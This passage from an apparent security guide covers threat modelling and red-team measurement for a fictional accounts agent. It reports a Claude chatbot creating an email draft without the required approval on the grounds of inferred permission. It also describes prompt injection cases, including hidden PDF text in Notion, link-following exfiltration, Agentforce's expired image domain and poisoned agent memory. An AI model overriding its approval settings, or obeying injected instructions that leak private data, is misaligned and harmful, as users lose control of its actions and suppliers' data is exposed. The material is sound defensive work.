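| False alarms | Alerts on ordinary work, per day or per hundred tasks | Alerts on honest suppliers' emails |
| Loss of legitimate task success | Share of ordinary tasks done properly before a change, minus the share afterwards | Fewer usable drafts |

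An attack success rate can change several-fold depending on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, usually the ones that looked promising, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt, the measure the paper uses, or 12.8% per submission.

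Median detection time can mislead too, because it leaves out attacks that nobody notices. If an alert catches two attacks out of ten, each after ten seconds, the median is ten seconds even though eight attacks were missed. The company should always report the detection rate beside the median.

Teams need to measure task success both with and without an attack. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an agent using the model DeepSeek V3.1 completed 94.4% of its tasks without an attack but only 79.5% under attack, even though the attacks achieved the attacker's goal just 23.2% of the time. Similarly, a poisoned email that doesn't make the accounts agent leak anything could still make its reply useless.

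### Why success and detection belong together

If the company measures only the attack success rate, it will count a failed attack as a win and a successful one as a loss, whether or not anyone noticed. Suppose the agent ignores a poisoned PDF and no log shows that anything odd arrived. The attack has failed, but the attacker can send another version tomorrow and the company won't know that anyone is trying. Now suppose a draft with one of Birch's prices reaches Alder, and within four minutes the analyst has suspended the agent and knows which email caused the leak. This attack succeeded, but the company can warn Birch and block the sender.

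Many published tests measure only whether an attack succeeds. In 2026, for example, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for commands that would set off alerts. A completed attack there shows what the model can do when nobody is trying to detect or stop it.

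The competition partly combined the two measures. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. The rates exclude harmful actions that the reply revealed, so they understate how often agents misbehaved. They also don't show whether a security team would have noticed the attack, since a reply can look innocent while the finance log contains eleven records that shouldn't be there.

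### How many attempts are enough

If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be quite high. The 95% upper bound for zero successes in *n* independent attempts is:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If an attack fails in all 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about 5% of such tests. To bring the bound below 1%, the red team needs about 300 attempts without a success.

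Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is *1 − (1 − p)^n*. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A test of 20 attempts would miss it about two times in three, so the company could run a careful exercise, see no successes, and still be vulnerable to an attacker who sends 50 emails.

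Comparing two versions takes more attempts than testing one. To tell a 10% success rate from a 5% rate, the red team needs roughly 435 attempts per version. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 20 attempts per version, the expected results are two successes for one and one for the other, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

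Large improvements are much easier to see. About 15 attempts per version are enough to tell a rate of 50% from one of 5%. The company can run a small number of tests on its clerk and analyst if it is looking only for large effects, and use automated runs in a simulation or the test copy to measure small differences.

### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That assumption is often wrong for agents, and the resulting estimates can be too high or too low.

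Repeating one email 50 times mostly tests that email. If the model nearly always ignores its wording, 50 repeats won't produce the 64%. A rough correction, for *n* attempts made up of groups of *m* repeats, is:

*effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of repeating the same attack, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). If the red team sends 80 emails five times each and ρ is 0.5, the 400 attempts give about as much information as 133 independent ones, so the team learns more from trying a new wording than from another repeat.

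An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. In the competition, participants saw the agent's response before trying again. Defenders can make later attempts harder, for instance by blocking a sender after the third strange email. The chance of success can also change by accident during the test, if an earlier email stays in the mailbox, the clerk becomes suspicious or the provider updates the model.

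### The US hijacking tests and later results

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. Its staff used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

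The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The staff then held a red-team exercise with the UK institute and designed attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the legitimate tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, chat and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% was low mostly because the attacks were old.

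The staff also tried attacks for five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, 25 times each. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded almost every time, rather than 80% of the time. The overall average combines cases where attacks almost never work with cases where attackers can count on success. For example, the figures would fit if attacks worked about 71% of the time in four-fifths of the cases and never in the rest.

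CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since a harmless email and a ransom demand don't deserve equal weight. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested hidden instructions against models that write compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average attack success rate of 10.7%, but the rate was between 0% and 5% in four categories of attack. At least one other category must have had a much higher rate, and a company would want to know which.

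Newer models resist attacks better, but attackers have succeeded against every model in the large tests. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Unlike a stranger who emails the accounts agent, participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

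Government results may become scarcer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026, has stopped publishing its research. Later the same month, though, it asked for comments on a draft about a different kind of test, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### A guardrail that halved the average risk

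Few studies measure the same system before and after a repair. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera did this with NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant. AI-Q searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and produces a report. These steps follow a fixed order, so in Anthropic's terms it is closer to a workflow than an agent.

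The researchers wrote 22 threats and, for each one, ran 21 attacks five times, for a total of 105 runs per threat. To save time, they inserted the malicious text directly into the search results instead of waiting for the assistant to find a poisoned page. Each run received a risk score from 0 to 1, and on many threats a partial success scored 0.5. Of the 22 threats, 19 succeeded at least once.

They then chose a small group of threats that made the assistant put an unrelated link or phrase in its report. They told the model, in the instructions for the final step, not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. The average risk score fell by about half, but for every threat in the group, at least one attack still reached the full score of 1.

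The halved average would be useful to a company that meets such attacks rarely and at random. But an attacker who can test wordings will look for one that still works, and in this experiment there always was one. The average can also fall when complete successes become partial ones, so it isn't an attack success rate. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they did not measure whether the change that halved the average also made the assistant's reports worse.

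The scoring also adds some uncertainty. A language model judged many of the threats, and on a sample of 99 reports it gave exactly the same score as a person 76.8% of the time. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions, a language model counted an average of 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a set of fixed rules counted 15.4%. A company that changes its judge between two tests could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in its agent.

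### Measures taken from the agent's trace

A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent read, called and received. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, defines eight measures, most of which a team can calculate from such records:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks policy |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of all the agent's actions that comply with policy |
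| Out-of-role action rate | Share of its actions that its role does not allow, counting both the tool and the parameters |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps on the threat graph from an untrusted input to a privileged action |
| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch contains it |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable deployments no longer have the weakness |
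| Retrieval risk score | Average risk of the documents the agent retrieved, weighted by how much it relied on each |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected cost that an attacker can run up over a fixed period |

The policy adherence rate and the unsafe action rate can give opposite impressions of the same event. If the accounts agent makes 20 permitted lookups and then one forbidden search, its policy adherence rate is about 95%, even though the only scenario in the test ended in a violation. The unsafe action rate is the better measure for a price leak.

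Privilege-escalation distance is useful for spotting a new shortcut, such as a tool that connects the mailbox directly to payments. But it counts every step equally, however difficult, so getting past a tired clerk adds as much distance as getting around a read-only password. The list also has no detection rate, so a purple team has to add one and measure the false alarms and lost work that come with detection.

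Dehghantanha recommends running such tests automatically whenever the agent changes and blocking a release if the unsafe action rate for any kind of attack rises by more than two percentage points. The survey also suggests a budget of, for example, 100 trials per kind of attack, which is too few to apply this rule reliably. If the true rate is 5% in both versions and each gets 100 trials, the new version's measured rate will be more than two points higher about one time in five by chance. Reliably telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 trials per version. A small team could treat a rise of more than two points as a reason to run more trials, and hold the release until they finish.

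### Why fixed test sets mislead

A team that uses the same attacks in every test can compare results between tests. Those results become less useful if the blue team also uses the attacks to improve its defences. For example, it might adjust a filter, rerun the attacks, find that two still succeed and adjust the filter again. After a few rounds the attack success rate reaches zero, because the filter now fits these particular emails. The rate is then a poor guide to how well the filter would handle a new email.

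Public sets have the same weakness, since model developers and attackers can read them too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public attacks hijacked the model. Testing with those alone would have missed vulnerabilities that the testers found by running a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack this way than other open-weight models, but less time than the closed US models.

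Borrowed attacks may also have been developed against the wrong model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a model from Alibaba, but had failed to transfer to any closed model. If the accounts agent runs on one of those closed models, the company should expect it to resist all 95, whatever its defences are like. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

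The usual remedy is to split the attacks into a part the blue team may study freely and a part the red team keeps secret for the final measurement. CAISI does something similar when it picks the best attack on one set of scenarios and reports the rate on another. The secret part also becomes less useful over time, because every result the blue team hears reveals a little about it, so the red team has to write new attacks for each round. The competition's organisers run it repeatedly for this reason, with several rounds in 2026 up to August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

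The old attacks are still worth running, because if one that the company had stopped starts to work again, something has broken.

### The accounts agent before and after

The company now measures what its repairs achieved by restoring the old version in the test copy and comparing it with the new one, which has the extra log field, the rewritten alert, exact matching for order numbers and the list of related companies. Both versions use the same model and instructions.

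The red team writes 80 poisoned emails and withholds 40 of them from the blue team. A program sends each poisoned email to both versions five times, resetting the copy between attempts. It also sends 400 different ordinary emails. Someone from accounts judges the drafts without knowing which version wrote them.

People can't take part in 800 attacks, so their share is smaller. For each version, the control team takes twelve cases in which the agent has already put Birch's prices in a draft, and the clerk and analyst handle them among ordinary work. They know that an exercise is on, but not which version is running. All the figures are invented:

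| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches another supplier's records | 140 of 400 (35%) | 142 of 400 (36%) |
| Alert within one minute of that search | 28 of 140 (20%) | 139 of 142 (98%) |
| Prices appear in the draft | 128 of 400 (32%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| False alarms on ordinary emails | 0 of 400 | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Usable drafts for ordinary emails | 380 of 400 (95%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
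| With staff: prices reach Alder | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| With staff: alert reaches the analyst | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12, after a median of 20 seconds |
| With staff: someone holds the draft in time | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12, after a median of three minutes |

The new alert clearly works. The rise from 20% to 98% is far too large to be luck, even if the five repeats of each email count as one attempt. The alert caught every search in tests with emails the blue team had studied, and 68 of 71 with emails the team had never seen. The second result is still good, and it is a better guide to how the alert would perform on new emails.

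The staff also stopped many more leaks after the repairs. Nine bad drafts got out before the repairs and one afterwards, a difference that would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. Combining the automated and staffed results gives a rough attack success rate for the whole path of 24% before the repairs (32% of emails produce a bad draft, and three-quarters of those get out) and 2.5% afterwards. The 2.5% is uncertain because it rests on a single leak in twelve bad drafts. The true share of bad drafts that get past the staff could be as high as 34%, which would raise the success rate for the whole path to about 10%.

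The table doesn't show that the agent resists hidden instructions any better. The fall from 32% to 30% could easily be due to chance, and none of the repairs would have caused it. The table also doesn't show how staff would react without a warning.

The effect on honest suppliers is uncertain. A drop from 95% to 93% is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about one, and settling the question statistically would take about 2,200 emails per version. Reading the 28 unusable drafts is quicker. If several of them answer suppliers who quoted only part of an order number, the exact matching is the cause and the tool owner can fix it.

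Six false alarms in 400 emails come to three a day at the normal workload, which an analyst can check. But if a real attack arrives once a month, he will see more than sixty false alarms for each attack. The company should measure his response again after he has worked under those conditions for a while.

The next repair will change what these measures mean. Once the tool owner limits the invoice tool to the sender's own records, searches will no longer return Birch's prices, and attack success on this path should fall close to zero. The alert will also stop firing, because it depends on the suppliers named in the results, so an attacker could try one wording after another without anyone noticing. The finance log should therefore also record each search from which the tool withheld another supplier's records, so that the blue team can still see and count the failed attempts.

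## Changes to tools, permissions and integrations

Limiting the invoice tool to a supplier's own records fixes a security flaw, but it also changes the agent and would silence an alert that the company spent a day repairing. Other changes come from people who aren't thinking about security, such as a manager who wants to save the clerk an hour a day. The company needs a way to tell which changes make its threat model outdated.

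### The rule for triggers

A trigger is a defined change or event that requires the team to review the threat model. A workable rule is to review the model when a change makes one of its assumptions false or opens an attack path it doesn't cover.

The obvious alternatives are worse. A team that reviews every change will soon approve most of them without careful checks. If a team reviews once a quarter and someone switches on the sending tool the day after a review, the agent could go three months without path 1's only preventive control. Reviewing only "major" changes could miss the sending tool, which may take only a few lines of configuration, and could prompt a review of a week-long move to a faster server that affects nothing in the threat model.

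Checking the assumptions alone can miss a new attack path. Suppose the company lets the agent read couriers' delivery notes so that it can tell suppliers whether their goods arrived. Assumptions A1 to A10 all remain true, yet anyone who can write on a delivery note can now write text that the model reads. The team would notice this only by asking whether the change opens a new path. After the review, the team can add A11, "Only suppliers, couriers and the company's own staff write text that the agent reads", which the next new source of text will contradict.

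The rule depends on which assumptions the team has written down. Nobody had listed assumption A10, that the finance log names the supplier of every record a search returns, until the joint exercise showed it was false. The rule can also miss a replacement model, as the list of assumptions did.

### Two trigger lists from ordinary software

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* is a guide from a security consultancy for clients whose systems it has already modelled. It suggests four questions for deciding when to update a threat model:

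1. Does the change add a component, such as a service or a third-party integration?
2. Does it add a trust zone, meaning a group of components where access to one gives access to the rest?
3. Does it introduce a new threat actor, such as a new user role?
4. Does it add a connection that crosses from one trust zone to another?

For each new connection, Trail of Bits then asks whether it violates an earlier security assumption, and whether anyone could use it to gain new privileges, data or outside connections. This test is close to the rule above. Trail of Bits also wants a named person to document the security implications of a significant change before developers merge it.

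The Cloud Security Alliance's *It's Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025) has a table of eleven triggers that lists the information to gather, the outputs to produce and the people responsible for each. It covers events that the four questions leave out, including red-team findings, changes to a cloud provider's default settings and a periodic refresh. One row, on AI, gives "new model" and "new tools" as examples of the same event. A team running an agent should treat them as separate triggers, because a new tool changes what the agent can reach and a new model changes how it behaves.

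The two lists would catch different changes to the accounts agent:

| Change | Trail of Bits' four questions | Cloud Security Alliance's table |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds the document-signing server | Caught as a third-party integration | Caught as a new supplier |
| The agent may send from the mailbox where it already writes drafts | Easy to miss, because the component and the connection are the same | Caught as a new tool or a change of permissions |
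| Sales staff may put questions to the agent | Caught as a new user role | Caught only if someone's account or role changes |
| The clerk stops checking short replies | Missed | No row fits |
| Someone switches off the finance log | Missed, because all four questions concern additions | Caught only if the company tracks that setting as part of its infrastructure |

Both lists come from systems in which engineers decide which components exchange data. In an ordinary program, the text of a delivery note reaches the email module only if somebody writes code to pass it there. In an agent, the result of every tool goes into the same prompt, and the model chooses its next call from all the tools available. A new tool therefore has a possible connection to every old one from its first day, even though nobody has drawn those lines on the diagram. Agents call for some further questions:

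- Can anyone new write text that the model reads?
- Can the agent now finish something that used to wait for a person?
- Does anything carry over from one task to the next?
- What could the new tool do together with each existing one?

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends reassessing an agent when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. It also says it is essential to test capabilities in combination. OpenAI sells agents and reports no measurements here, but the advice on combinations follows from how the prompt works.

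### Tools, write access and credentials

The team should judge a new tool by what its inputs can contain, because its name may be misleading. Willison describes a September 2025 attack on the agent in Notion 3.0, a workspace product. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to put clients' names and revenue into a web address and then search for that address. The search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a tool for reading the web could also send data out.

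A **wider scope on an old tool** is harder to spot because the tool's name in the inventory stays the same. Claude's web-fetching tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not make it build an address containing private data. But it also followed links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the model to spell out a user's name, city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. If the accounts agent's invoice tool began to return contracts too, the company would have a new asset to protect without adding a tool.

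**Write access** can restore whole branches of an attack tree. In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues found that a read-only database role eliminated one of the objectives needed to corrupt customers' bookings. Granting write access later would restore that objective and every technique beneath it. For the accounts agent, permission to edit invoices would make A2 false, and paths 2 and 3 depend on A2.

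Write access can cause trouble without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The guide defines "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the accounts agent, that outcome is an unsent draft today, a sent email once it has the sending tool, and a signed contract once it has the signing server. Comparing the maximum completed effect before and after a proposed change takes only a minute, so it is a good first check.

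**Shared credentials** let a change made for one system affect another. Suppose the purchasing department builds its own agent, gives it the accounts agent's finance login and then asks for edit rights. Once those rights are granted, the accounts agent can edit invoices too, although nobody has changed it. The finance log shows one account for both agents, and the company can't revoke the login for one without stopping the other. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials. The company can add A12 to its list, "No other program uses the agent's credentials".

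### New text for the model to read

A **new data source** matters even if the data sits inside the company. In September 2025, researchers published an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, that began with a web form for sales enquiries. Willison writes that the malicious text stayed in the customer records until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. A team adding a source should find out who originally wrote the text, because internal systems may store text written by outsiders.

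A **new MCP server** brings several changes at once. Besides making A6 false, the document-signing server returns signers' typed comments and accepts documents that leave the company. The team should enter these changes separately in the threat model, since removing one leaves the others in place. The team can also expose only the tools the agent needs. OpenAI notes that even in familiar services, searching for a record and changing it carry different risks, although both go through one connector. Its guide recommends blocking newly exposed actions until their owner has reviewed them.

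**Persistent memory** means notes that an agent saves during one task and reads in a later one. It makes A5 false and allows an attack to unfold over weeks. In March, a poisoned PDF attached to an email might cause the accounts agent to save a note that Alder has confirmed new bank details by phone. In May, the agent repeats this as fact in a draft reply to another email. The log links the draft to the May email, which contains nothing suspicious, and deleting the March email doesn't delete the note.

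The company's test procedure would miss this attack, because the red team resets the copy after every attempt. An agent with memory needs at least one scenario in which the team sends two emails without a reset between them.

### Sub-agents, new users and missing approvals

A **sub-agent** is a second agent that the main agent gives part of a job. It can make the system safer. For example, a sub-agent whose only tool reads PDFs can't look up Birch's prices, whatever the PDF contains. But its summary may pass the hidden instruction on to the main agent, and the program may label that summary as internal text. Adding a sub-agent makes A8 false, and the finance log now has to link a lookup to the original email through both agents. The safest approach is to treat a sub-agent's output as no more trustworthy than what it read.

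**New users** may use the agent for different purposes. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that someone could use a shared agent as a proxy for malicious actions. At the invented company, a salesman who can't open suppliers' bank details in the finance system could ask the agent for them. New users also add to the agent's workload. If it doubles to four hundred drafts a day, A4 becomes false even though the software hasn't changed.

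**Removing human approval** has the most evidence behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, an AI component that screens proposed actions, makes many of the decisions users used to make. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. According to Willison, only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

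Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm to try 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario added no information, the bound would be about 4%.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode as a whole let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The results are compatible, because a plainly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a useful action that goes slightly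 too far. Path 6, in which the accounts agent searches other suppliers' records unasked, is closer to the ambiguous tasks.

These percentages don't transfer to a clerk reading letters, but they suggest that human approval can be much weaker than a threat model assumes. Replacing it might even improve security. The company would still have to review the threat model, because A1 would be false and the new control would fail in different ways. Fatigue won't affect a classifier, but an attacker who finds a wording that passes can keep reusing it.

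### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Several small changes can together make an agent vulnerable to data theft, because the theft requires three capabilities and each can come from a different change. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

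A single integration can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data and provide a way to leak that data. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone could file, access private code repositories and create pull requests that could leak the private data. More often, people create this combination by using tools from several suppliers. A supplier can block leaks through its own product, but Willison points out that it can't protect users who mix tools themselves. He advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities at all.

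Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs at least supervision, such as human approval. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model's prompt no longer contains the earlier text.

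Today the accounts agent reads suppliers' emails and has access to private data, but the clerk controls what goes out. The sending tool would give the agent the missing property, the ability to send messages itself. For an email assistant, Meta suggests several ways to stay within the rule: accept email only from trusted senders, keep sensitive data away from the agent, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. Lists of trusted senders and recipients suit the accounts agent poorly, because Alder is a legitimate correspondent but mustn't see Birch's prices.

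Willison welcomed the Rule of Two in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because his own trifecta covers only data theft, whereas an attacker may also want an agent to delete or alter something. In a later comment on the piece, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An accounts agent with no access to the finance system could still email every supplier in the company's name and ask for refunds to a fraudster's account.

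The rule can also be hard to follow in practice. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs, which would struggle to do the job without both production data and web searches. A team in that position will be tempted to keep all the properties and rely on supervision, but the study of 1,053 testers shows that supervision may achieve little. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so the rule doesn't help with path 4, where the model confuses two suppliers.

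Meta's rule counts properties within a single session, so it doesn't account for saved notes that can carry an attacker's text into the next session. The rule also leaves open whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state.

Despite these faults, the rule is a better basis for design than a filter meant to recognise attacks. Willison also reports on a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and participants in a competition defeated all 12. Anthropic's newer result of no successes in 720 attempts is much more encouraging, but its 72 scenarios are a weaker test than an attacker who keeps adapting.

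The Rule of Two works well as a trigger for a new threat model when an agent gains its third property. It is less useful afterwards, because an agent with all three could gain ten more ways to send data out and still have the same three properties.

### Counting the data-theft paths

A simple count shows how later additions build on earlier ones:

*unattended data-theft paths = untrusted inputs × sensitive assets × outward channels*

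A channel is unattended if data can leave through it without a person's approval. In the count for the accounts agent, everything suppliers write is one input. The count applies only if the tool owner hasn't yet limited the invoice tool to the sender's own records.

| Version of the agent | Untrusted inputs | Sensitive assets | Outward channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 (suppliers' text) | 2 (prices, bank details) | 0 | 1×2×0 = 0 |
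| With the sending tool | 1 (suppliers' text) | 2 (prices, bank details) | 1 (email) | 1×2×1 = 2 |
| With the sending tool and the signing server | 2 (suppliers' text, text from the server) | 2 (prices, bank details) | 2 (email, documents for signing) | 2×2×2 = 8 |

The signing server by itself would create 2×2×1 = 4 paths. A reviewer who compared each addition separately with today's agent would find these four and the sending tool's two, but would miss two more that start with text from the signing server and end with an email. For example, a signer's comment could contain an instruction to email Birch's prices to a stranger. This attack requires both the signing server and the sending tool, so neither review would find it. Reviewers should compare each change with the agent as it will be once every other approved change is live.

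The same addition also matters more as the agent grows. Couriers' notes would add no unattended data-theft paths today, because the agent has no unattended channel. If the company added the notes to the version with eight paths, the count would rise to 3×2×2 = 12.

The count excludes every path that a person is supposed to block, so it was zero on the day of the joint exercise, when the clerk sent Birch's prices to Alder. It also excludes channels the team doesn't know about. Before the preflight check, the clerk's mail program fetched remote images from drafts, so the true count was two. In May 2026, Willison described a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened those messages, images in them could send data to an attacker.

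The formula covers only data theft, so it omits a forged contract, an altered invoice and anything that goes wrong without an attacker. It gives every path equal weight, however difficult or damaging. The count also depends on grouping. If the team counted the email text, the attachment, the quoted thread and the invoice field separately, the two paths with the sending tool would become eight, although the agent would be the same. The company should use the count only to compare versions grouped in the same way. A rise means new paths to examine, but a low count isn't evidence of safety.

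### Permissions that are hard to take back

Withdrawing a permission is the natural response when a review finds too many paths, but it may be difficult. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, published between 2024 and 2026, in which users set what an agent may do. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two updated their policies from users' decisions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

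Eleven of the systems used formal methods to specify permissions, but none enforced them with formally verified code. The enforcement may still work, but nobody has proved that it does. Twelve of the systems enforced permissions by fixed rules or by asking the user, which is more predictable than having another model judge each action.

The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were generally better at letting users change permissions, with some exceptions. Once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but reopened old sessions kept it. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" once created an email draft without approval. The chatbot's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the researchers' prompt.

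These products may have changed since the review. It also covers permissions that individual users set, whereas the accounts agent uses credentials that the company controls. But the finding still affects how the company should record the withdrawal of a permission. A settings page shows only what someone chose, so the team should also try the forbidden action, both in a new session and in one that began before the change. The threat model should list the permission until both attempts fail.

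### Changes that need no review, and removals that do

Many changes need only a line in the change record. Examples include giving the agent's replies a new sign-off, moving its program to a faster server with the same settings, and adding another supplier whose emails arrive and get checked in the usual way. Adding a tool that converts dates between formats also qualifies, provided the tool runs locally and connects to nothing. In each case, someone should be able to confirm that every assumption on the list still holds, that no new text comes in, and that no new action is possible.

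Edits to the standing instructions are harder to classify. Changing the greeting is harmless, but adding a line such as "resolve every query without asking the supplier for more information" encourages the agent to search where it shouldn't (path 6).

Removals are easy to overlook because they seem to reduce risk. But removing a log source calls for a new threat model, even though it gives the agent no new ability, because detection is part of the threat model. Suppose an engineer stops sending the finance log to the security team to save on storage. The agent's tools, permissions and path count stay the same, but the alert on lookups depends on that log. Without the data, the alert shows nothing during an attack, just as it would on a day without one.

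Removing a tool can also have side effects. If the agent can no longer search by order number, it may search by product instead and retrieve many more suppliers' records.

The attack on Salesforce's Agentforce depended on a removal of this kind. Salesforce's software loaded images only from web domains on an approved list, but the registration of one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it, and the agent's reply then sent data about sales enquiries to their server through an image address. Willison reports that Salesforce repaired the list and added a mechanism to control which outside links its agent can produce. Anyone who gives up a domain, an account or a supplier should also look for permissions that still refer to it.

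## Changes to the model and its capabilities

The company's planned switch to a newer language model contradicts none of the assumptions listed so far, so it would not trigger a review. A further assumption, A13, is needed: "The agent runs on the model version, settings and standing instructions recorded in the inventory." Any new model contradicts A13 and so triggers a review, but the reviewer still has to know what to look for.

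### What a new model can do with the same tools

A new model may follow hidden instructions more often than the old one, or less often. It may also get to the end of attacks in which the old model usually slipped up somewhere. If an attack takes *n* independent steps and the agent completes each with probability *p*, the chance of completing all of them is *p^n*:

| Reliability per step | Four steps | Ten steps |
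|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |

The better model is twice as likely as the old one to complete the four-step attack, but more than five times as likely to complete the ten-step attack. A team that rated a long attack path Low because the old model tended to fail partway through should therefore rate it again.

Real steps aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. An agent that misreads a record early on may get everything after it wrong. But an agent that notices its mistakes can try again. One independent retry per step raises an 80% success rate per step to 96%, which gives a 66% chance of completing ten steps, so a model that recovers well can be as dangerous as one that rarely errs.

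Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a large jump in capability between models. AISI gave three OpenAI models access to a simulated company network, without credentials for its domain, and asked them to take control of the research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, building or repairing their own tools as needed. The result shows that a list of what a model can reach may be a poor guide to what it can do there. It doesn't show that a well-staffed company would be compromised, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on attacks against real software with no planted flaws, where success on the easy challenges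 rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

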